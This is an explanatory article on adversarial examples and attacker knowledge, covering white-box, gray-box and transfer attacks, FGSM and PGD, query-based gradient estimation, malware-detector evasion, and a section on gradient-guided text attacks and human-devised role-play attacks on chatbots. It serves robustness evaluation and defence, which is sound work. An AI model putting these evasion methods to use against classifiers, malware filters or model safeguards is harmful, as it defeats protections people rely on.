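# White-box and black-box attackers in transfer attacks, and why full gradient access is treated as the attacker's best case

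## What the attacker knows: white-box, black-box and transfer attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model give a wrong or unwanted output. The model under attack is called the victim. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim's weights, the numbers set by training, and can use them to calculate which small change will do the most damage. An attacker without the weights has to use a black-box attack. One black-box method is the transfer attack, in which the attacker trains or downloads a different model, called the surrogate, calculates the change on that model, and sends the changed input to the victim in the hope that the victim errs too.

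In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace such attacks to 2004, when researchers got spam past simple filters by changing a few words in each email. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), credits two groups with independently discovering in 2013 how to attack a model by following its gradient, a method that later white-box attacks refined. This method requires the model's weights, which companies often keep secret, so it matters how much less an attacker can do without them. Security evaluations still usually assume that the attacker has the weights, in order to measure the worst case.

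### A classifier and its input gradient

Suppose a classifier identifies handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. Its input x is a list of 784 brightness values between 0 and 1, and its output f(x) gives a probability for each of the ten digits. The loss, L(f(x), y), measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct digit. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 90% and 2.30 when it is 10%.

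Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it. The attacker uses the input gradient, ∇ₓL, which gives, for each of the image's 784 pixels, the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel brightens. If the entry for a pixel is 2, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. If the entry is negative, the attacker darkens the pixel instead. Anyone with the weights can compute all 784 entries in a single backward pass.

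The attacker's change must stay within a perturbation budget, ε, because a large enough change could turn the image into a different digit. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred transfer attacks, describes the attacker as maximising L(f(x′), y) over all images x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε. The attack succeeds if the classifier labelled x correctly and mislabels x′. The value of p determines how the change is measured. With p = ∞, the budget caps the change to any single pixel value, and Wang and colleagues allow 16 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. With p = 1, it caps the sum of the sizes of all the changes. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, and robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack.

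One of the two groups of 2013 demonstrated an attack on such digits. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017, the year of the online copy) trained a linear classifier to tell "3" from "7" and then altered a "3" by following the gradient. They limited the total change to 5,000 grey levels, an average of about 6 levels out of 255 per pixel, and made it in steps of 10 levels. The classifier reliably labelled the result a "7", though the image only weakly resembled one.

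### The ladder of knowledge

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, what they may change, and what they know. In the digit case, the goal might be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or the label "7" in particular (a targeted one). Changes must stay within the budget and follow any rules the application imposes. For example, someone who disguises malicious software cannot delete the part that does the harm. White-box and black-box attackers differ in what they know, and there are more than two levels of knowledge.

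| What the attacker holds | What the attacker can compute | Names in use |
|---|---|---|
| The victim's weights and the details of its defence | The victim's exact input gradient | White-box, perfect-knowledge |
| Architecture, training method and data, but no weights | Gradients of freshly trained copies | Gray-box, translucent-box, limited-knowledge |
| Only data of the same kind | Gradients of a surrogate of the attacker's own design | Gray-box, black-box, limited-knowledge |
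| Queries that return scores | A numerical estimate of the victim's gradient | Score-based black-box |
| Queries that return labels | The position of the victim's decision boundary, point by point | Decision-based or hard-label black-box |
| No data and no queries | Gradients of whatever public model is to hand | Black-box, no-box |

An attacker with the weights has a complete working copy of the victim model, and can compute its gradient and check that an adversarial example works before sending it. An attacker who knows only the training recipe can train copies, but training normally starts from random weights, so the copies and their gradients differ from the victim's. The size of the difference depends on how much randomness the training involves. An attacker who has only a separate collection of digit images also has to guess the architecture.

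If the victim returns scores, the attacker can also estimate the gradient through queries, by brightening one pixel slightly and dividing the change in score by the change in brightness. Doing this for every pixel of a digit image takes 785 queries, including one for the unaltered image, and yields a single approximate gradient. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size that Wang and colleagues use, it would take more than 150,000. Practical query attacks therefore estimate the gradient from a limited number of random directions, or search at random without estimating it. According to NIST, recent query methods usually need fewer than 1,000 queries.

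This is harder when the attacker sees only labels, because a slight change to a "3" normally leaves the label at "3" and the attacker learns almost nothing. Attackers commonly start instead with an image that the victim already labels in the desired wrong way and move it towards the original in small steps, keeping only the steps after which the label is still wrong.

Without queries or suitable data, the attacker has to use public models trained for other tasks. These models can still learn general image features that the victim model also uses. A malware author who cannot test files against a company's filter before the attack is in roughly this position, or a somewhat better one if similar files are easy to collect.

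The table's order is a simplification. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in security research), describe the attacker's knowledge as a partial order, in which some pairs of items are unranked. Scores rank above labels, because anyone with the scores can find the label by picking the largest. But the architecture and a handful of the victim's labels are unranked, because neither can be worked out from the other. Fenaux and Kerschbaum also treat information about the model, the data, the training and the defence separately, since an attacker may know a lot about one and little about another. Their comparison of published results suggests that a transfer attacker can make up for most of the missing model information with knowledge of the data or the training process.

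### A transfer attack does use gradients

Transfer attacks usually rely on gradients, even though they are called black-box attacks. The attacker obtains a surrogate model, computes its input gradient, and changes the image step by step until the surrogate errs. Only then does the attacker send the image to the victim. The attack is therefore white-box with respect to the surrogate and black-box with respect to the victim. In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), the attacker has the surrogate's architecture, parameters and gradients, but has no gradients from the victim and sends it no queries while preparing the attack.

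Loose definitions cause some of the confusion. In their glossary, Wang and colleagues call the surrogate "the white-box model", but they also say that a key criterion for distinguishing white-box from black-box attacks is whether the attack uses the gradient. The two entries are consistent only if "the gradient" means the victim's gradient.

So the transfer attacker has the surrogate's gradient rather than the victim's. An image that fools the surrogate may not fool the victim, and without queries the attacker can only find out by attempting the attack. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) lists this lack of any guarantee as an important disadvantage of known black-box methods in general.

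### Perfect and limited knowledge in 2013

Biggio and colleagues used a more general framework, which some of them had recently proposed, to formally define two attackers, one with perfect and one with limited knowledge of a classifier that separates malicious inputs from legitimate ones. The classifier computes a number g(x) for each input x and labels the input malicious if g(x) is zero or more. The perfect-knowledge attacker knows the features (the measurements that represent each file), the type of classifier and the trained model itself. This attacker starts from a malicious sample x⁰ and looks for the x with the lowest g(x) within a distance d_max of x⁰.

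The limited-knowledge attacker knows the features and the type of classifier but has neither the trained model nor its training data, so it cannot compute g. Instead, it collects separate samples from the same source, trains a surrogate on them, and minimises the surrogate's function ĝ under the same distance limit. If the attacker can query the victim, it can label the samples with the victim's decisions, which makes the surrogate a closer match to the victim.

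Biggio and colleagues tested both attackers on PDF files, a common carrier of malicious code. They used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, split at random five times into 500 for training and 500 for testing. The classifiers used counts of about 100 keywords that describe a file's internal structure. Removing an object from a PDF tends to break the file, while adding one is easy, so the attacker could only add keywords, up to 50 of them. The researchers set each classifier to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless files and measured the share of malicious files that went undetected. The limited-knowledge attacker trained on 100 files, a fifth as many as the classifier under attack.

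An attacker with perfect knowledge could get malicious files past the linear classifier almost every time by adding 5 to 10 keywords. The paper describes the limited-knowledge attacker's evasion rate as "only slightly lower". It plots the exact rates against the number of keywords added for three families of classifier.

This is a striking result for an attacker who never saw the weights, but the set-up helped. The surrogate's files came from the same pool of 1,000 as the victim's. The attacker knew the features and the type of classifier, and used the victim's labels, although true labels worked about as well because the victim was seldom wrong. The linear classifier was also an easy case because its gradient is the same at every input. The best attack is to keep adding the keyword that counts most towards "legitimate" (usually /Linearized) until it reaches its cap, then move to the next.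 A surrogate that ranks the top few keywords correctly therefore produces much the same attack as the victim's own weights.

The neural networks in the same experiment resisted the plain gradient attack much better than the linear classifier did, even when the attacker had perfect knowledge, so having the exact gradient was not enough alone to make the attack strong. The search stalled after a few steps because g was almost flat over large regions, where its gradient was close to zero. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pushed the sample towards the features of known legitimate files, the evasion rate rose for both attackers.

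Four years later Biggio and Roli refined the scheme by dividing the attacker's knowledge into four components: the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. The perfect-knowledge attacker has all four. One limited-knowledge attacker has the features and the algorithm but must substitute other data and estimate the parameters. Another must also guess the algorithm. A "zero-knowledge" attacker has to estimate all four components. Biggio and Roli add that even this attacker knows something about the system. Someone attacking an animal classifier, for example, knows that its training data are pictures of animals and that its inputs are pixels.

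### One label for several attackers

In *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*, Ge, Chau and colleagues (2020) object to calling an attack "black-box" when the attacker knows how the victim was made. They call this a translucent-box attack. The attacker knows the architecture, the defence, the training algorithm and the distribution of the training data, and lacks only the final parameters. They reserve "black-box" for an attacker who can only send queries. They argue that a box with a known architecture is not really black, and that training surrogates is very different from issuing large numbers of queries. They also object to using "black-box" for attacks that ignore the defence, because a defence that works only against attackers unaware of it offers little security.

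The distinction matters because a translucent-box attacker can train several copies and use some of them to check whether an example is likely to transfer. In Ge and colleagues' procedure, the attacker trains 16 copies and looks for examples that fool 8 of them at once. The evaluators then treat each of the other 8 as the target in turn, and keep an example only if it fools at least 5 of the remaining 7. This check provides some of the confirmation that the missing weights would have given, without any queries.

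A wider survey shows how much else hides under the label. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, subtitled *Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, sorted 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers by four properties:

- whether the attacker can query the victim before the final attempt;
- how much the victim returns for each query: a label only, scores for the top few classes, or scores for all of them;
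- how far the attacker's data overlap with the distribution of the victim's training data: not at all, partly or completely;
- whether those data suffice to train a good surrogate.

Suya and colleagues' table has 24 cells, and 12 of them are empty. The empty cells include every setting in which the attacker has plenty of data but the data overlap only partly, or not at all, with the victim's. They consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice. Anyone can gather images from the internet, but few can sample from a company's private training set. Researchers have studied transfer attacks most where the overlap is complete, typically with a surrogate and a victim trained on the same public dataset. A high transfer rate from such a study therefore applies to an attacker who has the victim's training data but no access to the model itself. Suya and colleagues note that removing the overlap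 can cut attack success significantly.

Attackers also don't always make good use of the information they have. Only one published attack in the survey targeted victims that return scores for the top few classes, as many commercial services do. Suya and colleagues built a stronger attack for this setting, but it still mostly performed worse than an existing attack that used only labels. Combining resources can help far more than moving up one level of access. In a comparison on Suya and colleagues' 2024 poster for the same work, a random-search attack needed 2,317 queries on average to reach a 100% success rate, while a version with access to surrogate models needed 117.

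Papers since then have used the labels inconsistently. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026), an attacker who has the labelled training set but cannot query the victim counts as black-box. *AESOP* (2026) uses "gray-box" for an attacker who knows public facts about the architecture and uses gradients from surrogates of the same family. Both attackers would be grey-box under the definition in *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), which requires only that the attacker have similar training data. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reserves "black-box" for query attacks and treats transfer attacks as a separate class.

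Definitions of white-box access, the highest level of attacker knowledge, differ on whether the attacker must know the training data. NIST's general definition includes that knowledge, and NIST gives an attacker who has the parameters but not the data as an example of a gray-box attacker. Ge and colleagues would call the same attacker white-box, because computing the victim's input gradient requires the weights but not the training data.

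## What the victim's gradient gives an attacker

### The best single step

Suppose that the loss is a linear function of the input. Changing the input from x to x + η then changes the loss by exactly g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ, where g is the input gradient ∇ₓL and n is the number of input values. Suppose also that the budget lets the attacker change each value by at most ε. Each term of the sum depends on a single input value, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. Where gᵢ is positive, the best choice is ηᵢ = ε, and where it is negative, the best choice is ηᵢ = −ε. Either way the term equals ε|gᵢ|. The best attack is therefore

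x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL)

and it raises the loss by ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|), which is ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. No other change within the budget raises the loss further.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) called this the fast gradient sign method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Earlier explanations had blamed adversarial examples on the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linear behaviour is enough to cause them. If a linear model takes n input values and its weights have an average size of m, changing every input value by ε can move the output by εmn. As long as m does not shrink as n grows, the total effect grows with n even though the change to each value stays small. They expected neural networks to have the same weakness, because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make them easier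 to train.

Their experiments supported this. For logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability, the attack is exact, because the change that moves the score most also moves the probability most. With ε = 0.25 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, the attack raised the error rate of a classifier for "3" and "7" from 1.6% to 99%. For a neural network the formula is only an approximation, but at the same ε a maxout network still misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, which people could read easily.

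### An example with 784 inputs

For example, a linear classifier for the 28 by 28 digit images might have 784 weights, each either 0.05 or −0.05. A positive score means "7" and a negative score means "3". The classifier gives a certain "3" a score of −2, which corresponds to a 12% probability of "7" under logistic regression. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.1.

An attacker who knows the gradient brightens every pixel with a positive weight and darkens every pixel with a negative one. Each pixel adds 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 to the score, and all 784 together add 3.92. The score rises to 1.92, and the probability of "7" to 87%. (The example ignores the limits of the brightness scale. In a real image the attacker could not darken a pixel that is already black, so the gain would be smaller.)

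An attacker without the gradient might toss a coin to decide whether to brighten or darken each pixel, so each pixel is equally likely to add 0.005 to the score or subtract it. The total change averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.005 × √784 = 0.14. The gradient-guided change is 28 (√784) times this standard deviation. To turn the "3" into a "7", the random change would have to be more than 14 standard deviations above its average, which in practice never happens. For a typical random change to move the score by 3.92, ε would have to be 2.8, but brightness only runs from 0 to 1.

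The ratio reaches √n because all the weights here have the same size. If only 100 of the 784 pixels had any weight, it would be √100 = 10. The result is more general when the budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change instead of the change to each pixel. In d dimensions, random noise then has to be about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial change before it alters the label. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* proved this for linear classifiers, and Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended it to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary curves only slightly. Their estimates closely matched measurements on the deep networks of the time. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, found the same scaling in linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights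 for other kinds of noise, including noise with a limit on each input value.

Random noise is also a poor substitute for the gradient in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits with each pixel randomly raised or lowered by ε. The network misclassified 86.2% of fast-gradient-sign examples, compared with 89.4% after ordinary training and 17.9% after training on fast-gradient-sign examples.

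### Repeating the step

The loss of a neural network is only roughly linear, and only close to the starting image, so an attacker usually does better with many small steps than with one large one. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (Despite the name, the attacker climbs the loss.) It works as follows:

1. Start at the original image x, or at a random point within the budget around it.
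2. Compute the victim's input gradient at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry.
4. If a value has left the budget or the brightness scale, set it to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the loss no longer rises or the attacker runs out of steps.

In symbols, xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α·sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))), where Π is the projection. For example, suppose a pixel has an original brightness of 0.50, a budget of 0.10 and a step of 0.04. If its gradient entry is positive three times in a row, the pixel goes to 0.54, 0.58 and then 0.62, which the projection cuts back to 0.60. If the entry is negative at the fourth step, the pixel returns to 0.56, whereas the one-step attack would have left it at 0.60.

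The attacker needs a new gradient at each step because the gradient changes as the image changes. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is exactly linear as long as no unit switches between passing on its input and outputting zero, but even a small change to the image can switch some units, and each switch can alter the gradient.

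Two measurements show how a gradient becomes less useful as an attack changes the image. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, compared the gradients at successive steps of an attack on photographs and found a typical cosine of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means directions at right angles. The previous step's gradient is therefore still a good guide. But if each change in direction were independent of the one before, the cosine between the first gradient and the one ten steps later would be only about 0.35. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, found that adversarial changes correlate less with the gradient at the original image as they grow larger. Some even point against it, so an attacker who had only that first gradient would have moved the image in the wrong direction.

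An attacker with a single gradient from the victim could take one good step but would then have to guess. An attacker with the victim's weights can compute the correct gradient at every point the attack reaches. A transfer attacker can also take as many steps as they like, but every gradient comes from the surrogate, whose gradient may change differently from the victim's along the way.

### Is PGD the strongest gradient attack?

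PGD can get stuck at a local maximum, a point from which no small move raises the loss, while there might be a much higher maximum elsewhere within the budget. Mądry and colleagues investigated this by running PGD from many random starting points on networks for MNIST (a standard collection of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes).

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports an experiment that started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget for each of five images and recorded the loss at which each run levelled off. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, both for ordinary networks and for networks hardened by training on PGD examples. The runs ended at maxima about as far apart as random points are, at angles close to 90 degrees to one another, and the loss dipped along the straight line between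 any two of them. The loss therefore seems to have many separate maxima of nearly equal height.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" conjectures that no attack using only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will find inputs with significantly higher loss than projected gradient descent (PGD) does. It calls PGD a "universal" adversary among such first-order methods. If the conjecture is right, a network that withstands PGD will withstand every other attack of this type. The paper's hardened networks did withstand the other gradient attacks tried on them.

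Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated maxima with much higher loss might exist, since their experiments show only that gradient methods rarely find them. Even 100,000 starts cover very little of the space, because the permitted region around a 784-pixel image has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. Their conjecture also does not cover attackers who don't use gradients, and it helps little where a defence has made the gradients useless.

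Researchers have checked PGD against exact methods on small networks. A ReLU network is linear for any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, so a mixed-integer solver can search through the patterns and rule out large groups of them at once. The search takes a great deal of computation, but if it finishes, the solver has either found an adversarial example or proved that none exists within the budget. *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) contrasts this guarantee with heuristic attacks, which may miss the worst case.

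In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), a mixed-integer programming solver found an adversarial example for every test image on which PGD had succeeded, and for some on which it had failed. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) illustrates one such case. The model still classified an "8" as an "8" after the strongest change PGD found, but the solver found a change within the same budget that made the model classify it as a "2". That change lay in a corner of the permitted region, and following the gradients did not lead there.

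PGD, which follows the gradient, can come close to the true worst case. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) compared PGD with exact bounds on networks trained for provable robustness. Correcting for three known weaknesses of PGD changed the measured robust accuracy by 0.58 to 1.61 percentage points, and in one case brought it to within 0.46 points of the exact bound. The exact solver also needs the weights, so an attacker who has them can do somewhat more than follow the gradient.

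### Replacing the gradient with queries

The backward pass that gives the whole input gradient takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once. Without the weights, an attacker who sees scores can estimate the gradient by raising one input value at a time. For n input values, these one-sided differences take n + 1 queries per gradient, which Ilyas and colleagues put at 268,204 for Inception v3, an image classifier with 268,203 input values. A PGD attack of 40 steps would take 40 backward passes with the weights and about 10.7 million queries without them.

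Two-sided differences compare a slightly higher copy with a slightly lower one. They take 2n queries, but much of the error from curvature in the loss cancels out. *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples* (Hayes, 2018) shows why the extra queries can be worthwhile, in an experiment that measured slopes along random directions instead of pixel by pixel. The task was hard because each of 1,000 images had to end up with the label that the classifier considered least likely. With a measuring step of 0.01, a one-sided attack succeeded on under 10% of the images, while two-sided attacks succeeded on all of them. With a step of 0.0001, the one-sided attack succeeded on almost all of them too, and its median of 10,244 queries was the lowest in the comparison, against about 13,700 to 20,200 for the two-sided attacks.

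An attacker can save queries by estimating the gradient from a few random directions instead of hundreds of thousands of separate measurements. The attacker moves the whole image slightly along a random direction, measures the slope, multiplies the direction by that slope, and averages the results over several directions. The average points roughly along the gradient and becomes more accurate with more directions. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) reports that one such attack, *AutoZOOM* (2018), cut the number of queries per step from 2n to 2 without losing much accuracy. Other attackers have grouped pixels at random, or measured slopes only along the directions in which images vary most.

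An attacker can recover much of the gradient's advantage with a few queries, but recovering the rest takes many more. Fawzi and colleagues showed that if the attacker can search only a random m-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional input space, the shortest successful change is about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one overall. For the linear classifier with 784 inputs, measuring the gradient along 49 random directions would take 50 queries, and the attacker would then need a change about √(784/49) = 4 times as long as the shortest. Random noise would need to be 28 times as long.

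Attackers can also succeed without most of the gradient. In a test on 1,000 photographs, Ilyas and colleagues gave a one-step attack the correct sign for a random 20% of the input values and chose the other signs at random, so about 60% were right. The classifier mislabelled more than 60% of the images. In the 784-input example, getting 60% of the signs right would raise the score by 0.78, which is a fifth of the full effect but more than five times the standard deviation of a random change.

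The one-step attack uses only the signs of the gradient, so *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) proposes estimating the signs alone and using the answers to earlier queries to choose later ones. For example, an attacker can reverse the signs for a block of pixels at once and keep the reversal if the loss rises.

Ilyas and colleagues also proved that the random-direction method is close to optimal if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance, so any large saving in queries has to come from prior information. They used the similarity between gradients at successive steps and between the gradient entries of neighbouring pixels. With a limit of 10,000 queries per image, the plain random-direction attack failed on 22.2% of images and averaged 1,735 queries on the rest. Using both kinds of information cut the failures to 4.6% and the average to 1,117.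 A surrogate is another source of prior information, which is why access to surrogates reduced the queries so sharply in Suya and colleagues' comparison.

Some attacks don't estimate a gradient. Square Attack, which *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* described in 2021 as the state of the art, changes square patches at random positions in the image.

### A lower bound on the number of queries

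These counts are for particular attacks, whereas Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, asked how many queries any attack must make. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the correct labels and the training algorithm, but not the training data or the random choices made during training. The attacker sends q queries, receives one of two labels for each, and must then commit to a rule that assigns every input a change within the budget. Głuch and Urbanke define the query complexity as the smallest q that lets such an attacker, with 99% probability, cause at least half the error rate that an attacker with complete knowledge of the classifier could cause.

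Their lower bound rests on a counting argument. The answers to q two-way queries can come out in at most 2^q ways, so the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different rules. Let P be the largest share of the classifiers that training might produce against which any single rule does well enough. All the attacker's rules together then work against at most a share 2^q·P of them. To succeed with probability 1 − κ, the attacker needs

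q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/P).

If the best single rule works against one classifier in a million and κ is 0.01, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. If one rule works against nearly every classifier the algorithm could produce, the bound falls to about zero. The attacker could then work out the rule on copies, without querying the victim.

How fast the bound grows depends on the classifier. Głuch and Urbanke studied the nearest-neighbour method, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, on a synthetic task with two parallel line segments. They proved that to come within a fixed fraction of the white-box error, the attacker needs a number of queries at least proportional to the number of training examples. Each stretch of the decision boundary depends only on nearby examples, so the attacker learns little about one stretch from the shape of another. If the boundary were a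 straight line, the attacker could locate two points on it by binary search, and the number of queries would not depend on the number of training examples.

For networks with quadratic units that separate two concentric spheres in d dimensions, they argue for a bound proportional to d. They proved it for a simplified model of the network's errors, but only conjecture that it holds for the actual network. They also suspect that neural networks in general offer much less protection than nearest-neighbour classifiers. So the theory shows that an attacker without the weights can need many queries, but not how many a modern image classifier would require. The attackers in the experiments above also have an easier task, because they see scores and need to fool the victim on only one image at a time.

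### Testing in private

An attacker who has the weights can test an attack privately, but the test is reliable only if the attacker's copy includes the whole system. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that companies now often add further processing and defences around a model, which a test on the weights alone would not cover.

Private testing also lets the attacker fail many times with little consequence. If PGD succeeds from 5% of random starting points on an image, independently each time, a single run will probably fail, but 100 runs will include at least one success 99.4% of the time. The attacker can also try different step sizes and loss functions, or run the attack on thousands of images and use the most vulnerable. Mądry and colleagues' 100,000 restarts would be very hard to repeat against a remote service, because checking only the final result of each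 run would take 100,000 queries per image.

Finally, an attacker with a private copy of the victim model can prepare an attack without sending queries that the victim could observe. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) mentions two defences that compare each query with earlier ones, since an attacker's queries resemble one another more than ordinary users' queries do. Working on a private copy avoids these defences. A transfer attacker who sends no test queries avoids them too, but can't confirm beforehand that the attack works on the victim.

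### Why the gradient is a weaker guide for text

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can change a language model's input only by replacing whole tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. The model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient gives the effect of a tiny change to those numbers, but the replacement token's embedding may be far from the original's.

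The usual solution is to treat the loss as linear anyway. If eₐ and e_b are the embeddings of tokens a and b, replacing a with b changes the loss by approximately (e_b − eₐ)·∇L, with the gradient taken at a. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this approximation to attack text classifiers by changing single characters. One backward pass gives an estimate for every possible replacement. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 13,800 possible replacements, and computing their exact effects would take a forward pass for each.

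The estimate is unreliable because the linear approximation holds only for small moves, and an edit that looks small to a reader may be large for the model. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "local" to "loral", the nearest words in the classifier's internal representation became "moral" and "coral". Attackers therefore tend to use the gradient to shortlist edits. The attack in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) takes the 50 most promising tokens at each position and computes the true loss for each.

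Gradient access can be enough to defeat a classifier. The attack in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) cut one model's accuracy from 94.2% to 2.5%. Chatbots were harder to attack through text. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) found that gradient-guided text attacks failed even on test cases built so that a successful attack existed, although an attacker could easily control models that accept images by making small changes to an image. Rando and colleagues consider such searches over text extremely inefficient and close to random search. They say that white-box optimisation used to produce the strongest attacks, but that the best attacks on language models now often come from human experts, who use methods such as role play and long conversations that are difficult to search for automatically.

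## Why evaluations assume an attacker who knows the whole system

Evaluators treat full access to the model as the attacker's best case because an attacker who has the weights can still use any attack that doesn't need them. That includes attacks people devise without gradients, which are now often the best attacks on chatbots.

### The inclusion argument

Suppose a black-box attacker has some data, some computing power, a few public models and perhaps permission to query the victim. If this attacker also obtains the victim's weights, every attack that was possible before is still possible. The attacker can ignore the weights, train a surrogate and run the same transfer attack. Let B be the set of attacks available without the weights, W the set available with them, and S(a) the success rate of attack a. Since W contains everything in B,

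max S(a) over W ≥ max S(a) over B.

The best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best black-box attack, because an attacker with full access can also run any black-box attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, calls white-box attacks "a strict super-set" of black-box ones and concludes that they "should perform strictly better". This is slightly too strong, because the best white-box attack may be only as strong as the best black-box one. For example, if a transfer attack already fools an undefended classifier on every image, access to the weights cannot raise the success rate.

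The comparison also assumes that the attacker's other resources stay the same. Someone with stolen weights, a laptop and no suitable data might do worse than a well-funded group with a good surrogate model, and the argument can't be used to rank the two.

Full access is the attacker's best case even though a particular white-box attack, such as PGD, can miss an adversarial example that a transfer attack finds. Suppose PGD fools the victim on 60 of 100 images, and a transfer attack fools it on 50, including 15 that PGD missed. An attacker with the weights can run both attacks, check the results on its own copy of the model and send whichever version works. That attacker fools the victim on 75 images. Carlini and colleagues recommend that evaluators count an image as broken if any of their attacks breaks it.

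### The defender's worst case

If the best white-box attack leaves a model with 70% robust accuracy, then no transfer or query attack with the same goal and perturbation budget can push its accuracy below 70%. But a model with 70% accuracy against transfer attacks might have 0% accuracy against an attacker who has the weights.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, used this reasoning to test Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps. Drebin describes an app by a long list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it asks for permission to send text messages. It adds up the weights of the features that are present, plus a constant, and flags the app if the total is zero or more. The researchers considered five attackers:

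- one who changes nothing;
- one who runs a commercial tool for disguising code, without knowing anything about Drebin;
- one who knows the features and makes malware resemble harmless apps;
- one who also knows the learning algorithm and trains a surrogate;
- one who has Drebin's trained weights.

They thought it unlikely that anyone would obtain the weights in practice, but they included an attacker who has them because the result gives "an upper bound on the performance degradation" and a reference point for the other four attackers.

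With a linear classifier, this upper bound is easy to find. Suppose a malicious app scores 1.0, and the three most helpful features the attacker can add have weights of −0.5, −0.4 and −0.3. An attacker who knows the weights adds all three, and the score falls to −0.2. No attacker can succeed with two features, because the best two leave a score of 0.1. An attacker whose surrogate ranks the features wrongly may need five or six features.

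Demontis and colleagues then trained a more secure version of Drebin by capping the size of each weight. If the cap were 0.1 and the app still scored 1.0, an attacker would have to change at least 11 features, whatever they knew about the system. The more features an attacker has to change, the harder it is to keep the malware working.

Evaluators usually can't compute the best attack on a neural network, so they run the strongest attacks they can devise, and the robust accuracy they measure may be too high. If a badly tuned PGD attack leaves 70% robust accuracy, the best white-box attack might leave 20% and an ordinary transfer attack 40%. The inclusion argument is still correct, but the measured accuracy limits what a black-box attacker can do only if the evaluators' attack is close to the best possible one. For this reason Carlini and colleagues ask evaluators to imagine an "infinitely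 thorough" adversary and to check, for example, that doubling the number of steps no longer raises the success rate.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security engineers had a related rule long before machine learning. As *The Taboo Trap* (2018) recounts, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a system should withstand capture by the enemy, and should stay secure if everything about it except the key becomes public. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". The rule is practical because so many people build, sell and use a system that its design is hard to keep secret for long, whereas its owner can change a key quickly.

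*A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) applies a similar principle from computer security, "open design", which says that the design of a security mechanism should not be secret. One reason it gives is that a model that is a black box today may become a white box later. Secrecy makes attacks harder in the meantime, but an attacker who adapts to the defence can get around the secrecy.

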